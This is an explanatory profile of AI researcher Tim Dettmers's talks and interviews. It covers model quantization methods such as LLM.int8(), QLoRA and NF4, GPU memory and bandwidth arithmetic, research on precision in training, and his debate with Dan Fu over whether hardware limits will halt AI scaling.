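# Tim Dettmers's talks and interviews on quantization, compute and the future of AI

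## Who is Tim Dettmers, and where has he set out his views?

Tim Dettmers is a German computer scientist who works on making large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, run on cheap hardware. He is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. For most of his career his field was quantization, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits, saving memory but losing some accuracy. He is best known for two methods and a software library. LLM.int8(), from 2022, runs very large models with 8-bit numbers. QLoRA, from 2023, makes it possible to adapt a large model to new data on a single graphics processor while the model stays in 4-bit form. The library, bitsandbytes, packages his algorithms for other programmers. It is installed 2.2 million times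 a month, according to *Tim Dettmers*, a profile page from Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic funder that made him a fellow in 2024.

Before going into research, Dettmers completed an apprenticeship in Germany as a mathematical software developer, then worked as a software engineer in industrial automation while taking a degree in applied mathematics at the Open University, a British distance-learning institution. He taught himself machine learning largely online. He told the podcast Manifold that he used Kaggle, a website where entrants compete to build the most accurate predictive model, to try out neural networks he had programmed himself. In 2013 he reached 63rd place in the site's world ranking. According to his website, he then did a master's degree in Lugano, two internships at Microsoft, and a doctorate at the University of Washington under Luke Zettlemoyer. He published his first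 paper on 8-bit numbers in deep learning in 2016, well before language models became a consumer product.

In August 2024 Dettmers stopped working on quantization and turned to coding agents, which are language models that carry out programming tasks over many steps using tools. Dettmers (2026) explains that he switched because efficiency research had begun to bring diminishing returns and chatbots alone would not raise productivity enough.

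### Talks and interviews

Until 2024 Dettmers spoke mainly to specialists, and mainly about his own papers. On 2 December 2022 he spoke at the *Second Workshop on Efficient Natural Language and Speech Processing (ENLSP-II)* at NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference. In the abstract for his talk, *8-bit Methods for Efficient Deep Learning*, he said he would show that models can be trained and used in 8-bit without degrading their performance, with examples of up to 175 billion parameters. He gave a talk of the same title at Johns Hopkins University, which put the video on YouTube. Class Central's directory entry for the video is undated, but its list of contents ends with NF4, the 4-bit number format he published with QLoRA in May 2023, so he probably gave this version that year.

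During 2023 his talks moved from 8-bit to 4-bit quantization. He gave an invited workshop talk, *The Case for 4-bit Inference*, at ICML, another of the field's main conferences, and in October he spoke at Stanford's seminar on machine-learning systems. In *MLSys Seminar Episode 82*, Arora (2023) announced it as a lecture on how to get the most predictive performance out of each bit. QLoRA then earned him an oral presentation at NeurIPS 2023, which the conference gives to a small fraction of accepted papers.

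In early 2024 Dettmers was looking for a professorship and gave one lecture, "Accessible Foundation Models", at several universities. He gave it at Penn Engineering on 15 February and at Georgia Tech five days later; the Georgia Tech notice is titled *CSE Faculty Candidate Seminar* (2024). The notices from NYU, the University of Toronto and the University of Maryland, each titled *Accessible Foundation Models* (2024), carry the same abstract. A year later he taught much of this material in *Efficient Foundation Models via Quantization*, a lecture for Carnegie Mellon's course on advanced natural language processing.

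The interviews cover more topics, because the hosts asked for his opinions on matters he had not published on. The first, Manifold's *AI on your phone?* (2023), ranges from his schooling to the next three to five years of AI. He was a few months into his new field when he gave the Interconnects interview, *Interviewing Tim Dettmers on open-source AI*. On The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), he defended his essay "Why AGI Will Not Happen" against Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego and the company Together AI, who had written a rebuttal. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which for Dettmers means a system that can do everything humans can, including physical work. Dev Interrupted's *The best model for your team?* (2026) covers coding agents and the future price of using AI. Most recently, he was billed to give an online talk, Cohere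 Labs' *Frontier Local AI* (2026).

| Date | Occasion and host | Subject | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2022 | NeurIPS workshop | 8-bit training and use of models | Abstract |
| Undated, probably 2023 | Johns Hopkins University | The same, extended to 4 bits | Video; list of contents at Class Central |
| July 2023 | ICML workshop | The case for 4 bits | Title |
| 10 August 2023 | Manifold, Steve Hsu | Career, quantization, future of AI | Audio, transcript |
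| 23 October 2023 | Stanford MLSys seminar 82, announced by Arora | Compressing and adapting models | Abstract |
| December 2023 | NeurIPS, oral presentation | QLoRA | Entry in his list of publications; the paper |
| 20 March 2024 | NYU colloquium, Benjamin Peherstorfer | Making large models accessible | Abstract |
| November 2024 | Interconnects, Nathan Lambert | Open models, agents, limits of quantization | Audio, transcript |
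| Spring 2025 | Carnegie Mellon, Advanced NLP course | Quantization from first principles | Slides |
| 22 January 2026 | The MAD Podcast, Matt Turck, with Dan Fu | Whether hardware limits rule out AGI | Audio, show notes |
| 21 April 2026 | Dev Interrupted, Andrew Zigler | Coding agents, cost of AI | Audio, transcript |
| 8 September 2026 | Cohere Labs, Alejandro Salamanca | Running large agents on personal hardware | Advance announcement |

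The transcripts contain errors. Interconnects states that software generated its transcript and that someone then lightly edited it. In it, SWE-bench, a test in which a model repairs real software bugs, appears as "SweetBent" and "Speedbench". Dev Interrupted warns readers of transcription errors, and its transcript renders reinforcement learning as "reinforcement burning". The Manifold transcript also appears to come from speech recognition. It gives the age of the Open University, which dates from 1969, as more than 200 years, and a reader cannot tell whether the speaker or the software made the mistake. Readers can usually work out a garbled name from context, but seldom a garbled number, so his papers, slides and blog posts are more reliable sources for figures than his spoken remarks.

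Slides and abstracts don't record what a speaker actually said. The Carnegie Mellon deck has 150 slides of diagrams and short headings, without the spoken qualifications, and an abstract gives what a speaker planned to argue some weeks before the talk. Show notes are even more condensed, and those for The MAD Podcast give each guest's case about a line. Zigler, the Dev Interrupted host, also wrote up Dettmers's episode. His article, *State-of-the-art coding agents no longer require industrial-scale resources*, is easier to follow than the transcript, but much of the wording is Zigler's rather than Dettmers's.

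### Weights, bits and memory

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes a new list to the next layer. For example, inputs 2 and 3 with weights 0.5 and −1 give a weighted sum of 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−1) = −2. The weights hold what the network has learned. Engineers arrange them in rectangular tables, or matrices, so that a whole layer becomes one matrix multiplication. In the Carnegie Mellon lecture, Dettmers describes models with 50 to 100 layers and lists of at least 4,000 numbers passing between them. A square matrix 4,000 numbers wide holds 16 million weights. Dettmers looks for savings in matrix multiplication because, by his figures, it accounts for 95% of both the memory and the computation in a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models.

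A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, and *k* bits can distinguish 2ᵏ values: 65,536 for 16 bits, 256 for 8 bits and only 16 for 4 bits. Fewer bits therefore mean coarser weights and a smaller file. The size follows from one formula:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits ÷ 8

The parameters are, for practical purposes, the weights. A model with 10 billion of them takes 20 gigabytes at 16 bits, 10 gigabytes at 8 bits and 5 gigabytes at 4 bits. A 20-billion-parameter model at 4 bits therefore takes up as much room as a 10-billion-parameter model at 8 bits. In *The case for 4-bit precision*, Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2023) set out to measure whether a larger model at lower precision gives better answers than a smaller one at higher precision.

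A model's size affects its speed as well as the storage it needs. Language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. The GPU must move the weights from its memory to those units before it can multiply them, and the rate at which it can do so is its memory bandwidth. Suppose the 10-billion-parameter model, stored at 8 bits, runs on a high-end gaming card that moves about 1,000 gigabytes a second. To write one token, a unit of text about the length of a short word, the card must read all 10 gigabytes of weights, which takes ten milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about 20 billion operations. A card capable of 80 trillion a second finishes them in a quarter of a millisecond, and its arithmetic units sit idle the rest of the time. The card can therefore write at most 100 tokens a second, and halving the bits per weight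 would roughly double that limit. Gholami, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Quantization Methods for Efficient ML Inference*, also name memory bandwidth as the main bottleneck.

Companies can get around the wait by serving many users at once, which a person at home can't do. If a hundred users send requests together, the GPU can read each weight once and use it for all of them. Dettmers says in his lecture that companies therefore tune their systems for tokens per dollar, while individual users tune for tokens per second. Reading a prompt is efficient even for a single user because the model processes many tokens together, but it has to write its response one token at a time.

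All of this concerns inference, which means running a finished model to get output from it. Training is how the weights acquire their values. The model makes a prediction, and the software measures the error, works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to it, and adjusts every weight slightly. Developers repeat this over enormous quantities of text. Fine-tuning applies the same steps to a trained model, using a smaller, more specific dataset such as a hospital's notes or a company's code.

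Both kinds of training need far more memory than inference. Besides the weights, the GPU must hold a correction for each weight, and Adam, the usual algorithm for applying corrections, keeps two running averages per weight, normally at 32 bits each. For the 10-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, that makes 20 gigabytes of weights, 20 of corrections and 80 of averages, a total of 120 before counting intermediate results. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes can run such a model but has far too little memory to fine-tune it this way. In his NYU lecture, Dettmers offered a remedy for each stage, with LLM.int8() for inference, QLoRA for fine-tuning and, for training from scratch, a method called SWARM that links computers across continents over ordinary internet connections. He said SWARM was 80% as effective as a supercomputer.

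### Access for people with few resources

Dettmers's aim of making AI widely accessible has changed less than his methods. On Manifold he contrasted Google, which could run and adapt any model it liked, with a student who has a GPU box under the desk, and said he wanted to help "especially the people that have the least resources". He said he would not have become a researcher without free material on the internet, and he thinks language models could open a similar path for others if they can get access to the models and learn to work with them. The NYU abstract ends with a plan to make large models a hundred times more accessible. After changing fields, Dettmers still said his main goal was to make the best AI available to anyone, and he started building his coding agent with 32 GPUs, where large laboratories use hundreds.

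Dettmers also believes that scarce compute makes for better research. In *The best model for your team?*, he recalls an internship at Meta where he had hundreds of GPUs and ran experiment after experiment, but progressed more slowly than he had hoped. Back at his university, with far fewer GPUs, he had to choose each experiment carefully, studied the data more closely and made discoveries that he thinks he would otherwise have missed. This is one researcher's memory, and he may have done better at the university simply because he was further along by then.

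Papers that used bitsandbytes are better evidence than installation counts that the tools reached people outside the large laboratories. Dettmers's Carnegie Mellon slides list papers from clinical research, political science, education and manufacturing that used it within two years. Installation counts are harder to interpret because automated systems constantly reinstall such libraries, so the number of downloads is not the number of users. The users are not all poor, either. Dettmers remarked on Interconnects that many companies choose QLoRA because it is cheap.

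By September 2026, Dettmers's goals had grown, and Cohere Labs's announcement promised research agents of 300 billion parameters on a laptop. A model that size takes up 600 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 150 at 4 bits, which is still several times the memory of an ordinary laptop. To run it, he would have to compress the model well below 4 bits per weight, leave part of it on disk, or assume an unusually expensive laptop with more memory.

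## How does he explain quantization, and how far does he think it can go?

On Manifold, Dettmers explained quantization as a histogram. To store a number in 4 bits, the software sorts it into one of 16 bins and keeps only the bin's label. It later converts the label back to a single value for the whole bin, so numbers that shared a bin become identical. The simplest method makes all bins equally wide and stretches them to cover the largest value in the set, so one very large number widens every bin.

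Suppose a set of weights lies between −1 and 1, except for one outlier of 2. Sixteen equal bins, symmetric around zero, must then run from −2 to 2, so each is 0.25 wide. The ordinary weights fall into the eight bins between −1 and 1. Of the other eight bins, one holds the outlier and seven are empty. Three bits are enough to label eight bins, so the format uses 4 bits per weight but carries only about 3 bits of information. If the outlier were 4, the ordinary weights would fall into four bins and the format would lose another bit.

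Dettmers warned against discarding outliers as measurement errors, as an engineer in another field might, because a very large value in a neural network usually means that the network has detected something, such as a cat in a picture. Small errors in ordinary values do much less harm. He said that an early error in a fluid simulation makes the whole calculation go wrong, whereas a neural network has many detectors working in parallel and their errors average out. He therefore wants a format that fills its bins evenly and also keeps the largest values accurate.

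One remedy is to divide the weights into blocks and fit the bins to each block separately, so that an outlier reduces precision only in its own block. Each block needs its own stored scale, but a 16-bit scale for every 64 weights adds only 16 ÷ 64 = 0.25 bits per weight. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer found that, for the Pythia models, shrinking the blocks from 1,024 weights to 64 improved 4-bit accuracy almost as much as adding a fifth bit.

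### Outlier features and LLM.int8()

The most troublesome outliers are in the activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. LLM.int8() has to deal with these outliers because it rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits, so that the GPU can multiply them in 8-bit arithmetic. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) looked for outliers in models of up to 13 billion parameters and found that a few positions in the lists, the outlier features, hold values up to 20 times larger than the rest.

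In small models these features appear in only some of the layers. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers affected rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions from 35% to 75%. Ordinary 8-bit methods began to fail at about the same size. A model with 6.7 billion parameters produced about 150,000 outliers while reading 2,048 tokens, all in the same six features. Setting those features to zero raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 600 to 1,000%. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen features raised it by 0.1%.

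Dettmers gives an example in a blog post about the paper. A list of ten activations contains nine small values, such as −0.10, −0.28 and 0.34, and one outlier of −67. At 8 bits, the steps between storable values are 67 ÷ 127, or about 0.53. The −0.10 becomes 0, the −0.28 becomes −0.53 and the 0.34 becomes 0.53. Without the outlier, the only visible changes are from −0.29 to −0.28 and from 0.34 to 0.33. He writes that the larger errors caused by the outlier leave only noise after a few layers.

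Giving each token's list its own scale doesn't help, because most of the lists contain an outlier. LLM.int8() instead splits the multiplication in two. It uses 16 bits for every position that holds a value of 6 or more and 8 bits for the other 99.9% of values, then adds the two results. Models of up to 13 billion parameters have at most seven of these 16-bit positions, and the extra memory is about 0.1%. The 13-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 12.45 both at full precision and with LLM.int8(). Simple 8-bit rounding raised its perplexity to 19.08, which made it worse than a model half its size.

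These results suggested that models develop outliers as they get larger. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) tested this at the company Cohere by training models of the same design with different settings. One setting was weight decay, which penalizes large weights. At 6 billion parameters, raising it from 0.001 to 0.1 cut the accuracy lost to 8-bit rounding from 1.36% to 0.09%. Models trained in fp16 also lost more accuracy to this rounding than models trained in bf16, another 16-bit format that covers a wider range of magnitudes. With the most favorable settings, a model of 52 billion parameters lost only about 0.3% under simple 8-bit rounding. Ahmadian and colleagues did not train a second 52-billion-parameter model with unfavorable settings, so at that size they could compare theirs only with Meta's OPT models, which differ in other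 ways.

Later work supports this. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) describes a redesigned layer that greatly reduced outliers in a 7-billion-parameter model, just above the supposed threshold, without making the model worse at predicting text. Developers can therefore avoid most outliers if they plan for it. Dettmers and his co-authors had partly anticipated this. When they plotted outliers against perplexity instead of model size, the sudden jump became a smooth curve, and they suspected that size was only one of several causes. LLM.int8() is still useful to anyone who downloads a finished model, since they can't change how it was trained.

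### QLoRA and the NF4 format

LLM.int8() covers inference only. For fine-tuning, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, froze the model in 4-bit form and trained small additional matrices, called adapters, beside it. A layer that used to compute XW, its input times its weights, now computes

Y = XW + sXL₁L₂

where W is the frozen matrix, L₁ and L₂ are the adapters and s is a fixed scaling number. If W is 4,000 numbers wide and 4,000 high, it holds 16 million weights. Adapters of 4,000 × 50 and 50 × 4,000 hold 400,000 between them, or 2.5% as many. Training changes only the adapters, so only they need corrections and running averages. The GPU converts W back to 16 bits each time it multiplies, which means that QLoRA saves storage but not arithmetic. When Manifold's host, Steve Hsu, asked whether the adapters were quantized as well, Dettmers said that he kept them at higher precision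 so that training would stay stable.

For their 2023 NeurIPS talk, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues broke the memory down into bits per parameter. Their example was LLaMA2-70B, Meta's open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. LoRA, in the middle row, is the older method of training adapters beside a 16-bit model.

| Method | Weights | Corrections | Running averages | Adapters | Total bits | Memory for 70 billion parameters |
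|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16 | 16 | 64 | none | 96 | 840 GB |
| LoRA | 16 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 17.6 | 154 GB |
| QLoRA | 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 5.2 on the slide; the parts add up to 5.6 | 46 GB on the slide; 49 GB at 5.6 bits |

According to the slide, fine-tuning this model takes two consumer GPUs instead of 36. The slip in the addition matters slightly, because two 24-gigabyte cards hold only 48 gigabytes. It hardly affects the saving, since 5.6 bits is about one seventeenth of 96 bits, which matches the factor of seventeen Dettmers gave on Manifold.

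QLoRA's 4-bit format, NF4, applies the histogram argument to weights. The weights of a trained network roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with many near zero and few far from it. Bins of equal width would be crowded in the middle and nearly empty at the edges. NF4 makes the bins narrow near zero and wide at the edges, so that each covers an equal area under the curve and should receive one sixteenth of the weights. Dettmers calls the format information-theoretically optimal, meaning that nobody could guess a weight's bin better than by chance. QLoRA also sets one of the 16 values to exactly zero.

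NF4 works on blocks of 64 weights. A 32-bit scale for each block would add half a bit per weight, so QLoRA quantizes the scales too, storing them in 8 bits, in groups of 256, with one 32-bit scale per group. This reduces the overhead to 8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.127 bits per weight, which saves about 3 gigabytes on a model of 65 billion parameters.

Yoshida (2023), in *NF4 Isn't Information Theoretically Optimal (and that's Good)*, showed that the bins do not fill equally. Before sorting a block's weights into bins, the software divides them by the largest weight in the block. Large blocks tend to contain more extreme weights, so the division squeezes the rest closer to zero, and no single set of bins can suit every block size. In a typical block of 4,096 weights, fewer than 1% would land in the top two bins. At the usual block size of 64, Yoshida found that each bin received between 2% and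 9% of a real model's weights.

Yoshida then built formats whose bins did fill equally, and they performed worse than NF4. Another of his formats, designed to keep the average rounding error small, beat NF4 with some consistency only on large blocks. His objection counts against the claim that NF4 is information-theoretically optimal, but he stressed that it did not affect QLoRA's measured results. Dettmers, who had commented on Yoshida's draft, made the related point on Manifold later that summer that large weights matter more than small ones, so a format should give them more of its bits than an equal division would.

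### Running Llama 2 at home

On Manifold, Dettmers used the same 70-billion-parameter model, then a few days old, to show how quantization helps hobbyists. He said the model needs five consumer GPUs, while an ordinary computer holds two or three, or four with special extenders. He evidently meant the model at 16 bits, where its weights take up 140 gigabytes. That requires six 24-gigabyte cards, since five hold only 120 gigabytes, but his conclusion still holds because even five are too many for an ordinary computer. At 8 bits the weights take up 70 gigabytes and just fit on three cards, and at 4 bits they take up 35 and fit on two. He put the price of such a computer at about $5,000, or $4,000 with previous-generation cards.

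He also said that the 4-bit model generates about eight tokens a second on this hardware, compared with perhaps two at 16 bits. It is four times faster because memory bandwidth limits the speed, and the 4-bit model has 35 gigabytes of weights to read instead of 140. At 1,000 gigabytes a second, with the two cards working one after the other on their own layers, reading 35 gigabytes takes 35 milliseconds, which would allow about 28 tokens a second. The actual speed was lower because the software of 2023 was inefficient, and Dettmers expected updates to improve it.

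Measured speedups come close to the reduction in bits. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer cite a program for OPT-175B that cut the weights from 16 bits to 3, a factor of 5.33, and ran up to 4.46 times faster. They add that this holds only while a GPU handles few requests at once, fewer than about 60 on one common gaming card and 200 on its successor.

### Why 4 bits?

Dettmers and Zettlemoyer ran more than 35,000 experiments to find the best trade-off between model size and precision. They used models from five families, with 19 million to 176 billion parameters, and stored them at 3 to 16 bits per weight. They tested the models on four sets of questions about language and common sense, and compared those that took up the same total number of bits.

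For a given amount of memory, accuracy rose steadily as precision dropped from 16 bits to 4 and the models grew larger, but it fell at 3 bits. This was true of every model family and size except BLOOM-176B, which did slightly better at 3 bits, though not by a significant margin. The largest OPT and Pythia models scored little better than chance at 3 bits. Keeping the 2% of weights most affected by outliers at 16 bits recovered much of the lost accuracy, but 4 bits still gave better accuracy for the same memory.

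The recommendation has limits in practice. A card with 48 gigabytes can hold a model of 66 billion parameters at 5 bits but not one of 175 billion at 4 bits, so its owner should use 5 bits if no model of intermediate size is available. The experiments also used simple rounding, and methods that use sample text to adjust the rounding did better. In one test, such a method at 2 bits beat simple rounding at 3 bits. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer considered these methods the most promising way to go below 4 bits.

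### Is quantization exhausted?

By November 2024 Dettmers thought there was little left to discover in quantization. He told Interconnects that the problem was "kind of solved", and he uses this as one premise of his argument that GPUs will soon stop improving. He reasoned that when a network has seen little training data per parameter, its weights can change slightly without harm. As training continues, each weight stores more information, until its exact value matters. Since developers were training on ever more data, he expected the number of bits that models need to stay level or even rise.

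He based a separate forecast for training on this. Blackwell, then NVIDIA's next generation of GPUs, had built-in support for low-precision formats, and he expected most training to move to 8 bits once it arrived. He considered 6 bits borderline. He said 4 bits were "pretty good" for inference but "quite questionable" for training.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, published evidence for this view in the same month. Dettmers may have had their study in mind, since Kumar thanks him for his comments on it. They trained 465 small models at different precisions and with different amounts of data. For models trained at 16 bits and quantized afterwards, the following formula fitted the damage:

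damage = C × (Dᵃ ÷ Nᵇ) × e^(−P/γ)

D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits after quantization, while C, a, b and γ are constants fitted to the results. Because a and b are similar, the damage depends mainly on the number of tokens per parameter. It also grows exponentially as the bits decrease. Past a certain point, more training data makes the quantized model worse. Training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of computing power, but developers who want a small, cheap model use far more. Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, by Kumar and colleagues' figures.

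They found that a model trained at low precision behaves as if it had fewer parameters. Using fewer bits reduces the compute needed for each step, so developers can train a larger model, but below a certain precision the loss of effective parameters outweighs the gain. The best precision they found was 7 to 8 bits, and going below 4 would require models more than four times as large to make up for the loss. This result is close to what Dettmers told Interconnects, but it is based on models of at most 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers had also fitted the formula to whole-number formats, whose values are evenly spaced. When they trained with floating-point formats, whose values lie closer together near zero, the results began to depart from the formula at 4 bits, and floating point did better. *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025) reports that a follow-up study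 by other researchers found that the formula fits floating-point formats poorly.

Ten months after the interview, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (NVIDIA, 2025) called 8-bit training "widely adopted", as Dettmers had predicted. NVIDIA also reported successfully training a 12-billion-parameter model at 4 bits on 10 trillion tokens, more than 800 per parameter. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, it scored 62.58%, compared with 62.62% for the same model trained at 8 bits. The 4-bit model's prediction error was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. It was also weaker at programming, scoring 57% against 60% on one test, though NVIDIA suspected that this gap was partly noise.

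NVIDIA made 4-bit training work with techniques that Dettmers would recognize. Its NVFP4 format uses blocks of only 16 numbers, each with an 8-bit scale. Before some of the multiplications, a mathematical transformation spreads each outlier over its neighbors. The software also rounds the corrections up or down at random, so the errors cancel out on average. The training run was still only partly 4-bit. The engineers kept a master copy of the weights at 32 bits and 16% of the main layers at 16 bits, because training failed when they converted all the layers.

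If Dettmers's reasoning applied to this kind of training, the penalty should grow as a model takes in more data. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a larger model, includes a fairly direct test. The engineers copied the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched each copy to 16 bits and trained it a little further. The copies' prediction error was initially 0.27%, 0.28% and 0.25% lower than that of the 4-bit original, so the penalty had not grown even though the data per parameter had more than tripled. The test could understate the damage, because brief 16-bit training may not recover everything that a model lost earlier.

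These results promote chips that NVIDIA sells, but others have used the method too. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a model, with 4 billion parameters judging by its name, that was trained in NVFP4 for about 4.5 trillion tokens and then finished in 16 bits. Dettmers was right about 8-bit training but too pessimistic about 4-bit training.

Inference at 4 bits, which he never doubted, has also continued to work. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares a 16-bit model with its released 4-bit version. Both fixed 52.2% of the software bugs in SWE-Bench Verified. On Terminal-Bench, where a model works through a command line, the 16-bit model scored 24.4% and the 4-bit version 22.1%, but the 4-bit version scored higher on some other tests.

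His broader claim that quantization has little room left to improve is better supported than his forecast. In theory, a Blackwell chip does 4-bit arithmetic at least four times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. But Dory's developers gained only about 20% in overall training speed, because much of the work in a training run stays at higher precision. None of these runs went below 4 bits, and a 2-bit format can represent only four values.

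## Why does he think computer hardware is near its limit?

Dettmers expects chips to follow the same pattern as quantization, with large gains at first and then smaller ones that take more and more resources. He gives a physical reason in "Why AGI Will Not Happen", where he writes that useful computation requires a chip to bring numbers together in one place and then do arithmetic on them. Smaller transistors have steadily made the arithmetic more efficient, but they help less with moving the numbers, because the numbers still have to travel a distance.

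His example is the cache, a small memory in which a processor keeps data it will soon need. The three levels of cache, L1, L2 and L3, use the same technology, but L2 and L3 hold more than L1 and are slower. On a flat chip, a memory with four times the capacity takes four times the area, so a signal from its far edge has about twice as far to travel. Dettmers writes that the penalty for moving data grows with the square of the distance. That is true of the delay in a bare wire, whose resistance and capacitance both increase with length. Designers put amplifiers along long wires, which makes the delay closer to proportional to length, so he overstates the penalty somewhat, although larger memories are still slower.

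Most of a modern chip's area therefore goes to memory. Dettmers says a manufacturer could easily build a chip that performs ten quintillion operations a second, but its memory could never supply the numbers fast enough. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that the speed of 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth took more than three years to double. At those rates, arithmetic becomes about 130 times faster in a decade, while bandwidth grows only about eightfold.

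Heat is another constraint, since nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that a cooling system must remove. In the late twentieth century, smaller transistors also used less power, so processors could get faster without running hotter. By contrast, Del Sozzo and colleagues note that GPU performance gains have generally come with higher power use and higher prices. GPU chips have also grown almost as large as a lithography machine can print in one piece, so NVIDIA built Blackwell from two joined pieces of silicon.

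Dettmers thinks the design of the models is also close to the best possible. A transformer works on each token separately and uses a step called attention to gather information from the rest of the text. He sees these as the simplest ways to do local arithmetic and to move information over long distances, and calls the design "close to physically optimal". He told Interconnects that he spent about two years at Meta working on other designs and that none of them beat the transformer. His confidence comes partly from that experience, but it is weak evidence about designs he didn't try. According to the show notes of The MAD Podcast, real systems already use state-space models, which carry a compact summary of the text forward instead of looking back over all of it.

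### How the dates moved

In August 2023 Dettmers told Hsu that hardware was no longer getting much better. Companies could still gain by linking more GPUs, and he could imagine Google and OpenAI using a million. But data cannot travel between chips faster than light, so networking would eventually hold them back. He expected hardware to reach physical limits in about ten years.

In November 2024 he told Interconnects that the coming generation of GPUs, Blackwell, would "more or less be the last", though he added that this view was not fully validated. He was thinking mainly of arithmetic per watt, and he expected later gains to come from networking and more efficient data centers.

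In the December 2025 essay, Dettmers writes that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018 and that manufacturers have since added features that can each help only once. He lists 16-bit arithmetic, Tensor Cores (circuits that multiply small matrices in one step), high-bandwidth memory, a unit that moves data in the background, 8-bit arithmetic and 4-bit arithmetic. He thinks better memory and new ways of packaging chips could still help a little. Improvements to the rack, a cabinet of linked GPUs that work as one machine, could also help, but he thinks those will run out in 2026 or 2027.

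He also said AI developers had "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling". He argues that each equal improvement in a model's quality requires multiplying the computing power. While GPUs improved exponentially, developers' costs rose only steadily. Without better GPUs, those costs grow exponentially. In April 2026, Dettmers repeated on Dev Interrupted that gains in individual GPUs were over and that the work had shifted to racks, where room for innovation was also running out.

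His dates differ partly because they refer to different things: a single chip, a rack, or everything a company can build. Still, he moved his date for the end of scaling from about 2033 to 2027 at the latest. His claim that GPUs stopped improving in 2018 is also hard to reconcile with his 2024 forecast that Blackwell would be the last generation to improve, unless he counts using fewer bits as progress in one statement and not in the other. The essay gives no figures for the 2018 peak. Its list of later features also doesn't match the record, since Del Sozzo and colleagues date 16-bit arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory in NVIDIA's data-center chips to 2016 and Tensor Cores to 2017.

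### Dan Fu's reply

Fu leads the team at Together AI that writes kernels, the low-level programs that run on a GPU. His rebuttal, "Yes, AGI Can Happen", came out a week after Dettmers's essay. The two essays cover the disagreement in more detail than the show notes for Fu and Dettmers's January 2026 podcast debate.

Fu argues that developers waste most of the hardware they already have. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), which summarizes his essay, leading training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often reach only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic speed, and inference often reaches less than 10%. Fu expects better software and 4-bit training to recover much of this loss. He adds that developers trained today's models on older hardware, before clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs came into use.

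At 20% utilization, perfect software would make training five times faster, and a realistic improvement to 40% would double the speed. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic could at best double it again. At the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a fivefold gain equals a little over three years of chip progress. Fu's argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that progress will reach a limit in 2026 or 2027, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it will in the 2030s.

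Dettmers's essay already contains an answer for inference, which is that arithmetic units are not spare capacity if they are idle because memory cannot supply data fast enough. A gaming card that spends ten milliseconds reading weights and a quarter of a millisecond calculating has a utilization of 2.5%, yet its memory is working at full speed. In the interview *Reiner Pope*, the head of a chip start-up likewise says that response time cannot be shorter than the time needed to read all the parameters, and that high-bandwidth memory is "not getting hugely better". Low utilization in inference therefore results partly from the problem that Dettmers describes.

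This answer works less well for training, where the GPU processes many tokens for each weight it reads. Much of the inefficiency there comes from GPUs waiting for one another, which better software can reduce. Dettmers accepts that software still matters, and writes in his essay that a better open-source system could run a model of about 300 billion parameters as efficiently as OpenAI or Anthropic run theirs. But he regards this as catching up with the large laboratories, whose systems he considers nearly optimal. On Dev Interrupted he said that each efficiency gain makes the next one harder.

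SemiAnalysis (2026), a research firm that continuously tests AI hardware, reported a hundredfold improvement in serving the model DeepSeek V4 within 26 days. A gain that fast reflects poor software at launch more than hidden capacity in the chips, and nobody can repeat it every month.

Fu's point about lagging models has better support. In posts from late 2025 in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov compared how much memory linked GPUs can share. Servers with NVIDIA's H100, H200 or B200 chips offered 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes, and the newer Blackwell racks offered 14 to 20. A model with two trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at 8 bits per parameter, so it would not fit in any of the older servers but would leave most of a new rack free. Nesov wrote that too few of those racks existed for OpenAI to offer a model of that class as its main product. This also supports Dettmers's view that the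 larger gains had moved from the chip to the rack. However, he expected those gains to run out soon, and developers had barely begun to use them.

### What a dollar and a watt buy

Chips are hard to compare because manufacturers tend to quote speeds for numbers with fewer and fewer bits. A chip that performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long is not twice as capable in every respect. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that "Huang's law", a popular account of GPU progress named after NVIDIA's chief executive, mixes 16-bit and 4-bit figures and shows nearly double the rate of progress they found at fixed precision. They agree with Dettmers that numbers cannot keep getting shorter.

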